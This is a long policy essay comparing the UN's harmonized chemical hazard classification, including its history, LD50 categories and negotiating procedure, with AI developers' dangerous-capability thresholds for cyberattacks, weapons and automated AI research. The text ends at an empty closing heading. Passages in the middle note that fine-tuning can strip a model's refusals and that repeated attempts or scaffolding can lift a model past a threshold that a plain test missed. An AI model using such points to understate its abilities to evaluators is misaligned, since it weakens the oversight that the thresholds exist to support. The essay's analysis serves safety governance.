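# What chemical hazard classification can teach the harmonization of dangerous-capability thresholds in AI

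## Chemical hazard categories and AI capability thresholds

Chemical hazard classification sorts chemicals by the kind and severity of harm they can do, and the result determines what goes on the label. Countries used to follow their own rules, which differed enough that a product could be classified as flammable or cancer-causing in one country but not in another. In 2002 a United Nations committee adopted a common set of rules, the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS).

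Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to sort their models in a similar way. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, and lawmakers have started to write thresholds into regulation. These thresholds differ, so a model may need extra safeguards under one scheme but not another. Classifying models is also difficult because their abilities depend heavily on the software, tools and extra training that people add to them. Chemical regulators had a similar problem, since many products are mixtures that nobody has tested as a whole.

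### Differing rules for one chemical

Countries that regulated chemicals mostly required the same things, a label and a data sheet, but disagreed about where a hazard begins. According to the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), a company that wanted to trade abroad needed a large staff of experts to follow changes in the laws and prepare different labels. Many other countries had no system because building and updating one was too complex. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, an early American handbook, reports that some multinational companies put the number of separate hazard communication rules for their products at more than 100.

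The rules could differ even within one country. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulated chemicals in workplaces, the Department of Transportation regulated them in transit, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulated household products, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides. Each agency worked under its own statutes and, according to OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (2012), adopted its own requirements, so the same solvent could be classified differently in a factory and on a truck.

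### What the GHS is

The GHS has two parts. The first is a set of criteria for deciding whether a chemical is hazardous, in what way and how severely. The second is a common way to communicate the results, using standard symbols and phrases on labels and safety data sheets, the standard documents that give users a chemical's hazard information.

*Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a companion guide from UNITAR, the UN's training and research institute, describes the system as neither a regulation nor a standard. It has legal force only where governments write it into their own rules. The European Union did so through Regulation 1272/2008, as *Fulfilling the criteria for CLP classification* explains, and OSHA did so for American workplaces in 2012. OSHA forecast that the change would prevent 43 deaths and 521 injuries and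 illnesses a year.

Manufacturers or importers, rather than officials, usually classify chemicals by comparing existing data with the criteria. The GHS does not require new tests where accepted data already exist. AI developers now commonly judge their own models, and chemical companies have long done the same with their products, but using criteria that somebody else wrote.

A UN sub-committee maintains the system and revises it every two years. The eleventh revised edition came out in September 2025, according to CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025). The limits below come from the tenth edition, published in 2023.

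### Hazard classes, hazard categories and the LD50

A hazard class is a kind of hazard, such as flammability or acute toxicity. A hazard category is a grade of severity within a class, and Category 1 is the most severe. A Category 2 flammable liquid is not necessarily as hazardous as a Category 2 poison, and the United Nations warns against comparing categories across classes.

Acute toxicity covers serious harm, especially death, from a single or short exposure. It is the easiest class to follow because one number, the LD50, determines the classification in most cases. The LD50 is the single dose, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, that kills half of a group of test animals. J. W. Trevan devised the measure in 1927. For poisons taken by mouth, the preferred test animal is the rat. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison.

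For swallowed substances the GHS has five categories:

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Signal word | Hazard statement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

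The same result from a rat experiment can lead to different hazard labels under different rules. British regulations of 1993 included a schedule headed *Characteristic Properties of Dangerous Substances*, which defined "very toxic" as an oral LD50 of up to 25 mg/kg, "toxic" as 25 to 200, and "harmful" as 200 to 2,000. A substance with an oral LD50 of 250 mg/kg was therefore "harmful". Under the GHS, the upper limit for "toxic" is 300 instead of 200, so the same substance falls in Category 3 and its label has a skull and crossbones and the words "Toxic if swallowed".

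These limits are partly conventional. Toxicity does not change abruptly at 300 milligrams per kilogram, and the limits for Category 1 are ones that transport regulators already used. The mild end of the scale is vaguer. Category 5 covers substances that are not very poisonous but may endanger vulnerable people. A substance can be placed there on evidence other than an LD50, such as reliable reports of significant toxic effects in humans, and the United Nations discourages animal tests in that range. European law has only four categories, according to *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products*, so a substance with an LD50 of 3,000 milligrams per kilogram can have a GHS category but no European one. The GHS lets governments leave out categories from the mild end, though they should not move the limits of those they keep.

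The acute toxicity category also depends on how a substance enters the body, even if the substance is pure. An LD50 of 150 by mouth means Category 3, but the same figure through the skin means Category 2. The skin limits for Categories 1 to 4 are 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000, and the ceiling for Category 5 is 5,000 by either route.

### Hazard and risk

Everything so far concerns hazard, the capacity of a thing to cause harm, whatever the exposure to it. Risk is the likelihood and size of the harm once exposure comes into the account. The United Nations relates the two by a simple formula:

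hazard × exposure = risk

The formula is a reminder that reducing either hazard or exposure reduces the risk, though nobody actually multiplies a category number by hours of contact. A drum of Category 1 poison poses little risk in a sealed and guarded store, but the poison is still classified as Category 1.

GHS classification covers only hazard. The classifier finds the relevant data, reviews them and compares them with the criteria. How much of a vapor a worker may breathe in a day is a question of risk, which the GHS leaves to national authorities. Medicines show why the distinction is useful. A patient takes a known dose on purpose, and a drug regulator has already judged the risk at that dose acceptable, so the package insert describes that risk. The workers who make the drug may be exposed to quite different amounts, so they need to know the ingredient's hazard.

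The separation probably also made agreement easier, because two governments can agree on how poisonous a substance is while disagreeing about how much danger a factory worker should have to accept.

### Capability thresholds in AI

AI policy has several kinds of threshold, and people use the terms loosely. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines several of these terms. A threshold is a point, fixed in advance, above which extra protective measures become necessary. A risk threshold is based on the probability and severity of harm. A training compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train the model, which is easy to measure but only an imperfect proxy for danger. A red line marks abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

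They define a capability threshold by both what the model can do and the protective measures that would be adequate. They add that the term can be read more narrowly to mean the ability alone, with the measures as a response to crossing the threshold. The narrower reading is closer to the GHS because both separate the size of the hazard from the decision about what to do. On that reading, a capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, at which the model needs stronger safeguards. Developers publish their thresholds and the safeguards tied to them in policies known as safety frameworks.

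Experts only partly agree on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. Schuett and colleagues surveyed them on options that included more safeguards, a notice to the company's board or to the government, a pause in development, and a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). Of 379 people invited, 166 took part in the autumn of 2024, responding to some or all of 98 statements. Most agreed that a company should disclose publicly that a threshold has been crossed and inform key stakeholders, but they did not agree on what else it should do. They generally agreed that thresholds should be verifiable, enforceable, justified and future-proof, and should account for uncertainty. The questionnaire also covered international harmonization, but it is not among the agreed qualities listed in the summary of results. The survey is some evidence of what experts thought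 two years ago, but weaker evidence that thresholds are a good idea, since the questions may have suggested that they are, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge.

The chemical terms "hazard" and "exposure" apply reasonably well to AI. Hazard corresponds to dangerous capability, and exposure corresponds to who can reach the model and what barriers they face. A model with a dangerous capability may therefore pose little risk if only a few vetted people can use it. The terms fit less well when we have to specify what has the capability.

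### Why the same weights can fall on either side

Training produces a model's weights, the learned numbers that govern how it turns an input into an output. The same weights can be run in many ways. A user can type in a question and take the first answer. A programmer can also wrap the model in scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and work in many steps. The tools might include a web browser or a program that runs code and returns the error messages. A model that writes a faulty program on the first try may well repair it after receiving the error message, without any change to its weights.

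The computing budget matters too, and here a little arithmetic helps. Imagine a threshold at success on half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and a model that solves each task in one attempt out of twenty. With one attempt per task it scores 5% and falls far below the line. Suppose now that the tester can afford *k* attempts and can recognize a success, which is easy enough when the program either gets in or does not. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

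1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.05 and *k* = 14, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%, so the same weights cross the threshold when given fourteen attempts. In practice it would usually take more than fourteen, because attempts are seldom independent. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge tends to fail each time for the same reason. More attempts still raise the score, so it means little unless the tester also reports the attempt budget.

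Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights to produce a new set. It can cost far less than the original training, and outsiders can do it too if the developer has published the weights. Fine-tuning can add skill in a narrow field. It can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, which can make earlier test results misleading. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents scores zero on a test of chemical weapons knowledge, even if its weights encode most of the answers.

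Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do. When it is poor, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to draw it out. A capability result is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do. The LD50 has its own uncertainties, but poor elicitation is not one of them. Schuett and colleagues list the current limitations of model evaluations among the obstacles to setting and applying capability thresholds.

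Acute toxicity varies with the route of exposure, but there are only three routes (mouth, skin and lungs), and the GHS gives criteria for each. There is no such fixed list of ways to equip a model, and people keep inventing new ones after it is released.

### Merging categories and classifying combinations

It is debatable whether AI policy should borrow from other industries at all. The questionnaire from Schuett and colleagues included the statements that AI risk thresholds should draw on those of other industries and that those industries' thresholds do not apply to AI. The GHS is a somewhat different model because it harmonizes hazard criteria but not risk decisions.

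One question is how countries with different hazard categories agreed on a single set when each had laws, labels and industries built around its own, and whether AI developers and lawmakers could do something similar. The other is what rules could classify an untested combination of weights, scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning. The GHS has such rules for chemical mixtures. A classifier may reason from tests of similar mixtures or calculate a value from the ingredients. But these rules apply to mixtures as the GHS defines them, in which the substances do not react with one another, and a model and its tools may behave more like substances that do.

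## How the chemical systems were merged

Common UN rules covered the transport of chemicals by ship, train and aircraft for decades before anyone tried to unify the rules for factories and shops. The GHS grew out of those transport rules. Negotiators took about ten years to get from a political mandate to an adopted text, and they spent much of that time comparing existing systems.

### Common rules for transport, separate rules for the rest

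Lube Tech's *Global Harmonisation of Hazard Communication* (2017), a trade article that first appeared in November 2000, traces the story back to 1952, when the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions, asked one of its committees to study how to classify and label dangerous substances. In 1953 the UN's Economic and Social Council set up a committee of experts on the transport of dangerous goods, which published its first recommendations in 1956. The UN bodies for shipping and civil aviation based their own rules on these recommendations, and most UN members eventually wrote them into transport law.

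No common system existed outside transport. The European Communities, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States each developed their own rules for workers, consumers and the environment, and a country's transport rules often disagreed with its rules for other sectors.

The ILO took up the problem again in 1989 with a resolution on harmonizing these systems, and in 1990 it adopted a convention on chemical safety at work. A country that adopts the convention must have a system for classifying and labeling chemicals, according to training slides that the United Nations issued in 2017. Countries that had no system presumably found a ready-made one more attractive as a result.

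The ILO then studied how large a task harmonization would be. Experts reviewed its report in Geneva in November 1991, and the updated version reached the ILO's director general in December 1992. The study named four existing systems as the ones to harmonize:

- the American rules for workplaces, consumers and pesticides
- the Canadian rules for the same three sectors
- the European directives on dangerous substances and preparations ("preparations" was the European word for mixtures)
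- the UN transport recommendations.

These four systems became the main basis for the GHS. The experts also looked at other countries' rules as proposals developed, and at least one final limit probably came from outside the four.

### The mandate and the division of labor

The mandate came from the UN Conference on Environment and Development, or Earth Summit, in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its action plan, Agenda 21, called for a globally harmonized system of classification and labeling "if feasible, by the year 2000". *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling* calls this mandate the most important single force behind the GHS.

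The work began before the summit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had agreed in November 1991 to take part, and a coordinating group had existed since January 1992. The European Commission, Sweden and the United States led a clearing-house on acute toxicity and environmental hazards. According to the Union of International Associations (UIA), its first proposals were generally considered an acceptable basis for further negotiation. The summit gave the work a deadline and the backing of governments.

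In 1994 an intergovernmental forum in Stockholm split the deadline, asking for classification criteria by 1997 and for labels and data sheets by 2000. The negotiators missed both dates, though not by much for a project of this size. They had mostly finished the criteria for single substances by late 2000 and finished the whole system in 2001.

No international organization covered every aspect of chemical classification, so the coordinating group split the work by expertise. The UN transport experts and the ILO handled physical hazards such as explosion and fire. The OECD handled health and environmental hazards because it already maintained guidelines for testing chemicals, and it later took on mixtures. The ILO, which had long experience with labels and data sheets, handled hazard communication. The coordinating group set the scope and principles and assembled the final document.

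The labeling group included representatives of twelve nations, four representatives of industry and four of workers, according to Concawe (2000), the European oil companies' environmental association. China and Brazil were among the twelve, so countries whose rules were not "major" still had some influence on the result.

### What the negotiators agreed before discussing limits

The coordinating group adopted ten principles early in the process. Several of them settled questions that could otherwise have come up again in every hazard class.

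One principle of the talks was that harmonization should not reduce the level of protection for workers, consumers, the public or the environment. Without it, the easiest compromise would often have been the laxest limit under discussion, because nobody would have had to label anything new. The principle pushed the talks toward stricter limits, but it did not protect every label, as the numbers below show.

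*Classification rests on intrinsic properties.* This kept exposure, and with it most arguments about acceptable risk, out of the talks. The text says "principally" because, as a footnote explains, classifiers sometimes have to consider a substance's physical state, such as its pressure and temperature, or what it turns into. The negotiators therefore allowed for a few hazards that appear only when a substance meets something else, such as the flammable gas that some substances give off when they touch water.

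*Every system will have to change.* This principle, which also called for transitional measures, meant that no government could insist that its own rules become the world standard, and that none would be the only one rewriting its rules. The American guide lists some of the expected changes. OSHA, Canada and the European Union would all have to change their acute toxicity criteria, and the transport sector would adopt new limits for Categories 1 to 3. The American agencies would have to add pictograms to labels, while Canada and the European Union would replace their existing ones.

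The GHS follows the principle that existing valid data count, so it does not require retesting of chemicals that already have accepted data. This saved money, spared animals, and removed what might have been industry's best argument against the project. According to OSHA's *Comparison of Hazard Communication Requirements*, neither the old American workplace rule nor the GHS requires any testing for health hazards.

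Accepting old data sometimes required a conversion rule. Some laboratories had tested inhaled poisons for one hour and others for four. The GHS limits are for four-hour exposures, so under the draft that the United Nations circulated in October 2002, a classifier divides a one-hour result by 2 for gases and vapors and by 4 for dusts and mists. For example, if a vapor kills half the test animals at 3 milligrams per liter of air in a one-hour test, the converted value is 1.5, which puts the vapor in Category 2 (over 0.5, up to 2) instead of Category 3.

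Under the other principles, harmonization would cover labels and data sheets as well as criteria, and organizations of employers, workers and consumers would take part. Warnings had to be understandable to the people who would read them, and companies could keep business information confidential within limits that national authorities set. Some test methods might need to be adapted to the new system. The group defined harmonization as a common basis from which each sector selects the elements it needs, an idea that became the building-block approach. A transport regulator could therefore accept the cancer criteria without requiring cancer warnings on trucks.

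### The OECD's four steps

The OECD set up a task force for health and environmental hazards, which followed the same procedure for each hazard class. The United Nations describes it as follows:

1. The task force analyzed the existing systems in detail, including their scientific basis, their rationale and the way people used them in practice.
2. It drafted a harmonized system with criteria for the hazard class and each of its categories, and amended the draft after discussion.
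3. It tried to reach consensus on the revised draft. Where it failed, it identified the specific points of disagreement and put them into a new draft as alternatives for further discussion.
4. It sent the final proposal to the OECD's senior chemicals committees for approval, and from there to the coordinating group for inclusion in the GHS.

The first step produced separate analyses for eye damage, skin irritation, allergic sensitization, reproductive harm and several other subjects. Officials who had applied one system for their whole careers had to learn how the others worked. For mixtures, where the systems differed most, an OECD expert group held a workshop solely on how the existing systems worked. OECD's *Draft Summary Report of the Workshop on Familiarisation with Existing Classification Systems* (1999) came seven years after the Earth Summit.

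The third step, listing the disputed points as alternatives, is probably the cleverest part of the procedure. A body that works by consensus can stall on one disputed number, because anyone who objects to the number has to object to the whole proposal. Listing alternatives let the task force keep the rest of the proposal and turned a general objection into a choice between two written options.

Where existing systems had similar criteria for a hazard class, the task force could adopt them almost unchanged. Where the systems differed, it sought agreement first on the science (test methods, interpretation of the data and the level of effect that should cause concern) and then on the criteria. For a few classes, no existing system had criteria, so the task force wrote them.

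The group on physical hazards used a similar process but had an easier job, because transport regulators already shared definitions, test methods and criteria for most of these hazards. The group started from those. Part of its work was checking that rules written for trucks and ships also served workers, consumers and the environment.

### One substance under the old rules and the new

Lube Tech listed how different systems in 2000 would classify a substance with an oral LD50 of 257 milligrams per kilogram. The United States, Canada, Japan and Korea classified it as "toxic", the European Union, Australia, Malaysia and Thailand as "harmful", and New Zealand as "hazardous". India classified it as non-toxic and China as not dangerous. In international transport, the classification depended on whether the substance was a liquid or a solid.

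Some of these results differ because the systems set different limits. Britain's 1993 regulations followed the European limits, under which "toxic" stopped at 200. OSHA's workplace rule used "toxic" for anything from 50 to 500. The mildest group in the transport rules ran from 50 to 500 for liquids but only from 50 to 200 for solids.

| System | Relevant range of oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Result at 257 mg/kg |
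|---|---|---|
| European Union, before the GHS | 200 to 2,000 | Harmful |
| US workplaces, before the GHS | 50 to 500 | Toxic |
| Transport of liquids, before the GHS | 50 to 500 | Slightly toxic |
| Transport of solids, before the GHS | 50 to 200 | Not classified |
| GHS | 50 to 300 | Category 3, "Toxic if swallowed" |

Before the GHS, a solid with this LD50 could be shipped to an American factory without being classified as a poison, then count as "toxic" once workers opened the drum. One real chemical in this range is m-cresol, which is used in industry. NITE, a Japanese government institute that evaluates chemicals, cites an oral LD50 of 242 for it and places it in Category 3.

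The example also shows what "protection must not fall" meant in practice. Protection rose overall, but some substances got milder labels. For swallowed poisons, the GHS made the European classification stricter in some ranges and looser in none. Substances with an LD50 between 200 and 300 moved up from "harmful" to "toxic", and those between 25 and 50 moved up from "toxic" to the categories labeled "fatal". In the United States, a substance with an LD50 of 400 was "toxic" under the old workplace rule and is only "harmful" in Category 4. But the old rule's acute toxicity definitions stopped at 500, and Category 4 continues to 2,000, so many more substances now carry some warning. In transport, liquids between 300 and 500 dropped out of the classified range, while solids between 200 and 300 were added.

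Definitions of flammability varied in much the same way. Regulators measure flammability by the flash point, the lowest temperature at which a flame or spark will ignite the vapor above a liquid under set test conditions. Liquids with lower flash points generally catch fire more easily. According to the flammability chart in *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, the European range ended at 55°C (131°F), while American workplace rules covered liquids up to 93°C (200°F) and called those in the upper part of the range "combustible." A liquid with a flash point of 65°C was therefore combustible in an American factory but not flammable under the European rules. The negotiators chose the wider range, and the draft definitions that the United Nations (2001) circulated count any liquid with a flash point of up to 93°C as flammable.

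### Where the limits came from

Since toxicology offers no natural boundaries, the negotiators mostly chose among limits already in use. The United Nations' *Health Hazards* (2009), the toxicity part of the third revised edition, states that the acute toxicity scheme has five categories to accommodate existing systems.

Like the Category 1 limit, which came from transport, the Category 2 limit of 50 was already in use, as OSHA's boundary between "highly toxic" and "toxic". The upper limit of Category 4, 2,000, was the old European limit for "harmful".

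That left the boundary between Categories 3 and 4, which was 200 in Europe and 500 in the United States. According to the UN training slides, negotiators found a compromise limit for acute toxicity in the Japanese requirements. The slides do not give the number, but it was very likely 300, which lies between the European and American limits and fits Lube Tech's list, where a substance at 257 was "toxic" in Japan. A limit already used in Japan had a practical advantage over an average such as 350, because regulators and companies there had experience with it. It also meant that neither Europe nor the United States had to adopt the other's limit.

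The scale had five categories, so each sector could use only the ones it needed. Transport regulators needed only the three most severe, while workplace and consumer regulators could also use the less severe ones.

The limits for swallowed poisons have stayed the same since the 2002 draft, but the upper limit of Category 4 for inhaled gases rose from 5,000 parts per million in that draft to 20,000 by the 2009 edition. The committee could correct a limit later without reopening the whole agreement, which probably made it easier to accept some doubtful numbers at the start.

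### Disputes that were harder to settle

In late 2000, Lube Tech listed the differences between the European and American systems for classifying mixtures among the major remaining obstacles. The negotiators agreed that a test of the whole mixture could normally decide its classification, but they had not agreed whether this should apply to cancer, genetic damage and reproductive harm. They also had not yet agreed on how to treat ingredients that strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

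Category 5, the mildest grade of acute toxicity, was also contentious. Only some systems had a use for such a category, so the negotiators made it optional.

A small difference in a scoring rule could change whether a substance was classified as a skin irritant. Testers put the substance on the skin of animals and grade the redness and swelling on a scale that goes up to 4. Under the old European rule, a substance was an irritant if its average score over three days was above 2.0. The draft GHS rule raised this threshold to about 2.3 and required two out of three animals to meet it, though persistent inflammation could also qualify. It also added an optional category of mild irritants for scores between about 1.5 and 2.3. A substance that scored 2.1 would lose its European irritant classification unless the authority adopted the optional category or the inflammation persisted. Lube Tech predicted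 that harmonization could remove labels from a few substances while adding them to many others, and this is one way that could happen.

Other arguments were about how much evidence should be required. For reproductive harm, people disagreed over whether one statistically significant study was enough to classify a chemical, and over how much weight to give the rest of the evidence. For cancer, the negotiators sorted chemicals by the strength of the evidence that they cause it, and left potency, meaning how much of the chemical it takes, for later. For allergic sensitization, they considered separate categories for strong and moderate sensitizers, but nobody had validated the animal tests for telling them apart, and testing on people was not widely acceptable. Without a working test, they could not settle the matter by choosing a middle value, as toxicologists could when they chose 300 for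 a boundary between 200 and 500.

The negotiators also considered making the system binding but decided that this was impracticable for the time being. Governments could therefore accept the criteria without promising to enact them. This helped to produce an agreement, but it also limited implementation. UNITAR's *GHS Implementation Experiences and lessons learned* (2021) cites a 2019 assessment that most countries had not yet implemented the system.

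In June 2001 the OECD sent the United Nations its finished criteria, the 230-page *Classification criteria for health hazards and hazards to the environment (including mixtures)* (2001). A UN sub-committee, which the Economic and Social Council had created in 1999 to look after the system, adopted the GHS in December 2002. The Council endorsed it in July 2003, and the United Nations published the first edition that year.

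### What made agreement possible, and how much of it AI has

Industry had a reason to want the GHS because following many sets of rules was expensive, and Concawe expected savings if the American and European systems could be merged. Companies also knew that switching would be expensive, since they would have to rewrite every data sheet. But they would pay most of that cost only once, whereas under differing rules they paid again for every new product and every new market.

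AI developers face only some of this pressure. A developer that writes its own safety framework is barely affected when a competitor chooses a different threshold. Differences become a burden when several governments each require their own tests, definitions and reports for the same model, so how much industry wants a common system will largely depend on the number of such laws. Unlike chemical companies, a developer can sometimes avoid the problem by withholding a model from one country while serving the others over the internet, without having to relabel containers.

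The chemical negotiators also inherited more than forty years of shared transport rules. These gave them working definitions and tests for physical hazards, and acute toxicity limits already used in sea and air transport. The officials were also used to negotiating with one another, in a committee with a permanent staff. AI policy has no comparable set of long-established, widely used hazard categories. Whoever harmonizes capability thresholds will have to start from frameworks and laws that are only a few years old, many of which are still being revised.

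The biggest difference between the chemical case and AI is in the tests. American and European regulators disagreed about whether "toxic" should stop at 200 or 500, but both numbers were LD50s on the same scale, so a compromise number made sense to everyone. Two AI thresholds may not share a scale. As the earlier arithmetic showed, changing only the number of attempts can move a model across a threshold. Agreeing on a 50% threshold would therefore settle very little unless the agreement also fixed the number of attempts, the tools and the scaffolding.

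This also weakens the principle of accepting existing data, which helped greatly to make the GHS affordable. A well-run rat study from 1980 is still useful, and a one-hour inhalation result can be converted by dividing it by 2 or 4. Nobody has a similar factor for converting a model's score without tools into its score with them. Results may also go out of date as people find better ways to use the same weights. An AI agreement could still accept earlier evaluations, but probably only as lower bounds on a model's capability.

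Time is another problem. The GHS took ten years from Rio to adoption. The toxicity of m-cresol did not change in that time, but AI developers release new models several times a year. A ten-year negotiation would be too slow to decide what to do about any particular model, though its criteria could still apply to later ones. Interim thresholds with a fixed review date would suit AI better than a long search for final numbers.

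Some parts of the chemical procedure don't depend on these conditions. AI developers and governments could agree at the start that all of them will have to change something, and record their disagreements as written alternatives instead of letting one disputed threshold block the rest. The OECD's first step, comparing existing systems, is even easier because it requires no treaty or common test, and many of the AI frameworks and laws are already public.

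## Comparing the AI thresholds now in force

The OECD's task force started work on each hazard class by comparing the systems countries already had. For AI, that means comparing company policies and a few laws. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks.

Three of the leading developers' frameworks get the most attention: Anthropic's (current version from July 2026), Google DeepMind's (September 2025) and OpenAI's (April 2025). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

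### What the twelve frameworks share

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, went through twelve published policies and counted their common elements. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the totals:

| Element | Policies that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Accountability mechanisms | 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
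| Rules on how often to evaluate | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

These totals make the policies look more alike than they are, because METR counted how many policies have thresholds without comparing where they set them. Someone who counted chemical laws the same way in 1990 would have found the word "toxic" in many of them but missed that they set different cutoffs for it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and supports each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

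Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it is willing to accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. This is the most worrying result for harmonization, because two companies can both write "severe" and mean quite different things.

The scores measure whether a commitment exists on paper, not whether it is a good one or whether the company keeps it. Another team might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 34% applies to a version that is no longer in force.

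### Cyberattacks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

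A model is Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Both thresholds describe what the model can do and do not compare that with what attackers could do without it.

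Google DeepMind has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it by giving attackers enough uplift, meaning extra help compared with a world without generative AI, to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This threshold is closer to what the GHS calls risk than to hazard, because expected harm depends on how many attackers there are and what they attack.

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, its 2025 policy mentioned sophisticated cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also omits it. The company still tests for cyber abilities, but no result automatically triggers safeguards under the policy.

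Suppose a model can break into reasonably well-protected office networks on its own, but criminals can already hire people to do this cheaply. OpenAI would rate the model High. Google DeepMind might not consider its threshold met, because the added harm could be small. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for this capability.

OpenAI has already used its upper threshold, Critical. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and explained it as what the model can do "with the right tools and access". So OpenAI rated Astra together with its tools, although the threshold does not specify which tools a tester should supply.

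### Biological and chemical weapons

The three companies are closer here because all consider how much a model helps someone build a weapon, though they differ on who that person is.

Anthropic has two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and then use them. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if it lets a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists.

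OpenAI's High threshold also concerns a model that helps beginners with some relevant training make a known weapon. Its Critical threshold covers a model that helps experts develop a dangerous new one, or that can run the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns people with low to medium resources and, again, additional harm on a severe scale.

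The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a beginner who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If 5% of beginners could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 15% with a 2023 chatbot, and 30% with a new model, the new model would make success six times as likely by the 2021 baseline and twice as likely by the 2023 one. An advantage of the older baseline is that uplift does not appear to shrink just because last year's model was already dangerous.

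### Automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. Such a model could bring about the other dangers before anyone is prepared for them.

Anthropic's threshold is crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one.

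A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated research. One sign of it would be sustaining, for several months, a pace that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another for a model that can replace any Google team working on improving AI, at about the same cost.

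Anthropic has repeatedly revised the wording of its thresholds. It introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, automating entry-level research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because a staff survey had a small sample.

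Anthropic also changed the threshold itself in February, April and July 2026. The earlier wording had left open whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In the July change, Anthropic decided that it would not be met in that case.

| Threshold | What it measures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: OpenAI High and Critical | Ability | None |
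| Cyber: Google DeepMind | Uplift and expected harm | No generative AI |
| Known weapons: Anthropic | Uplift to people with basic training | None stated |
| Known weapons: OpenAI High | Uplift to beginners | Tools of 2021 |
| New weapons: Anthropic | Uplift to a well-funded team | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| New weapons: OpenAI Critical | Uplift to experts, or ability to do the whole job | None stated |
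| Weapons: Google DeepMind | Uplift and expected harm | Harm without the model's help |
| AI research: Anthropic | Pace of progress, or replacing all researchers | Expected pace and fastest sustained pace without much AI help |
| AI research: OpenAI High | Help to each researcher | Researchers in 2024 |
| AI research: OpenAI Critical | Pace of progress, or fully automated research | Pace in 2024 |
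| AI research: Google DeepMind | Pace of progress, or replacing a team | Historical rates |

Only OpenAI's Critical thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons mention giving the model tools. The rest leave the equipment to whoever runs the test.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

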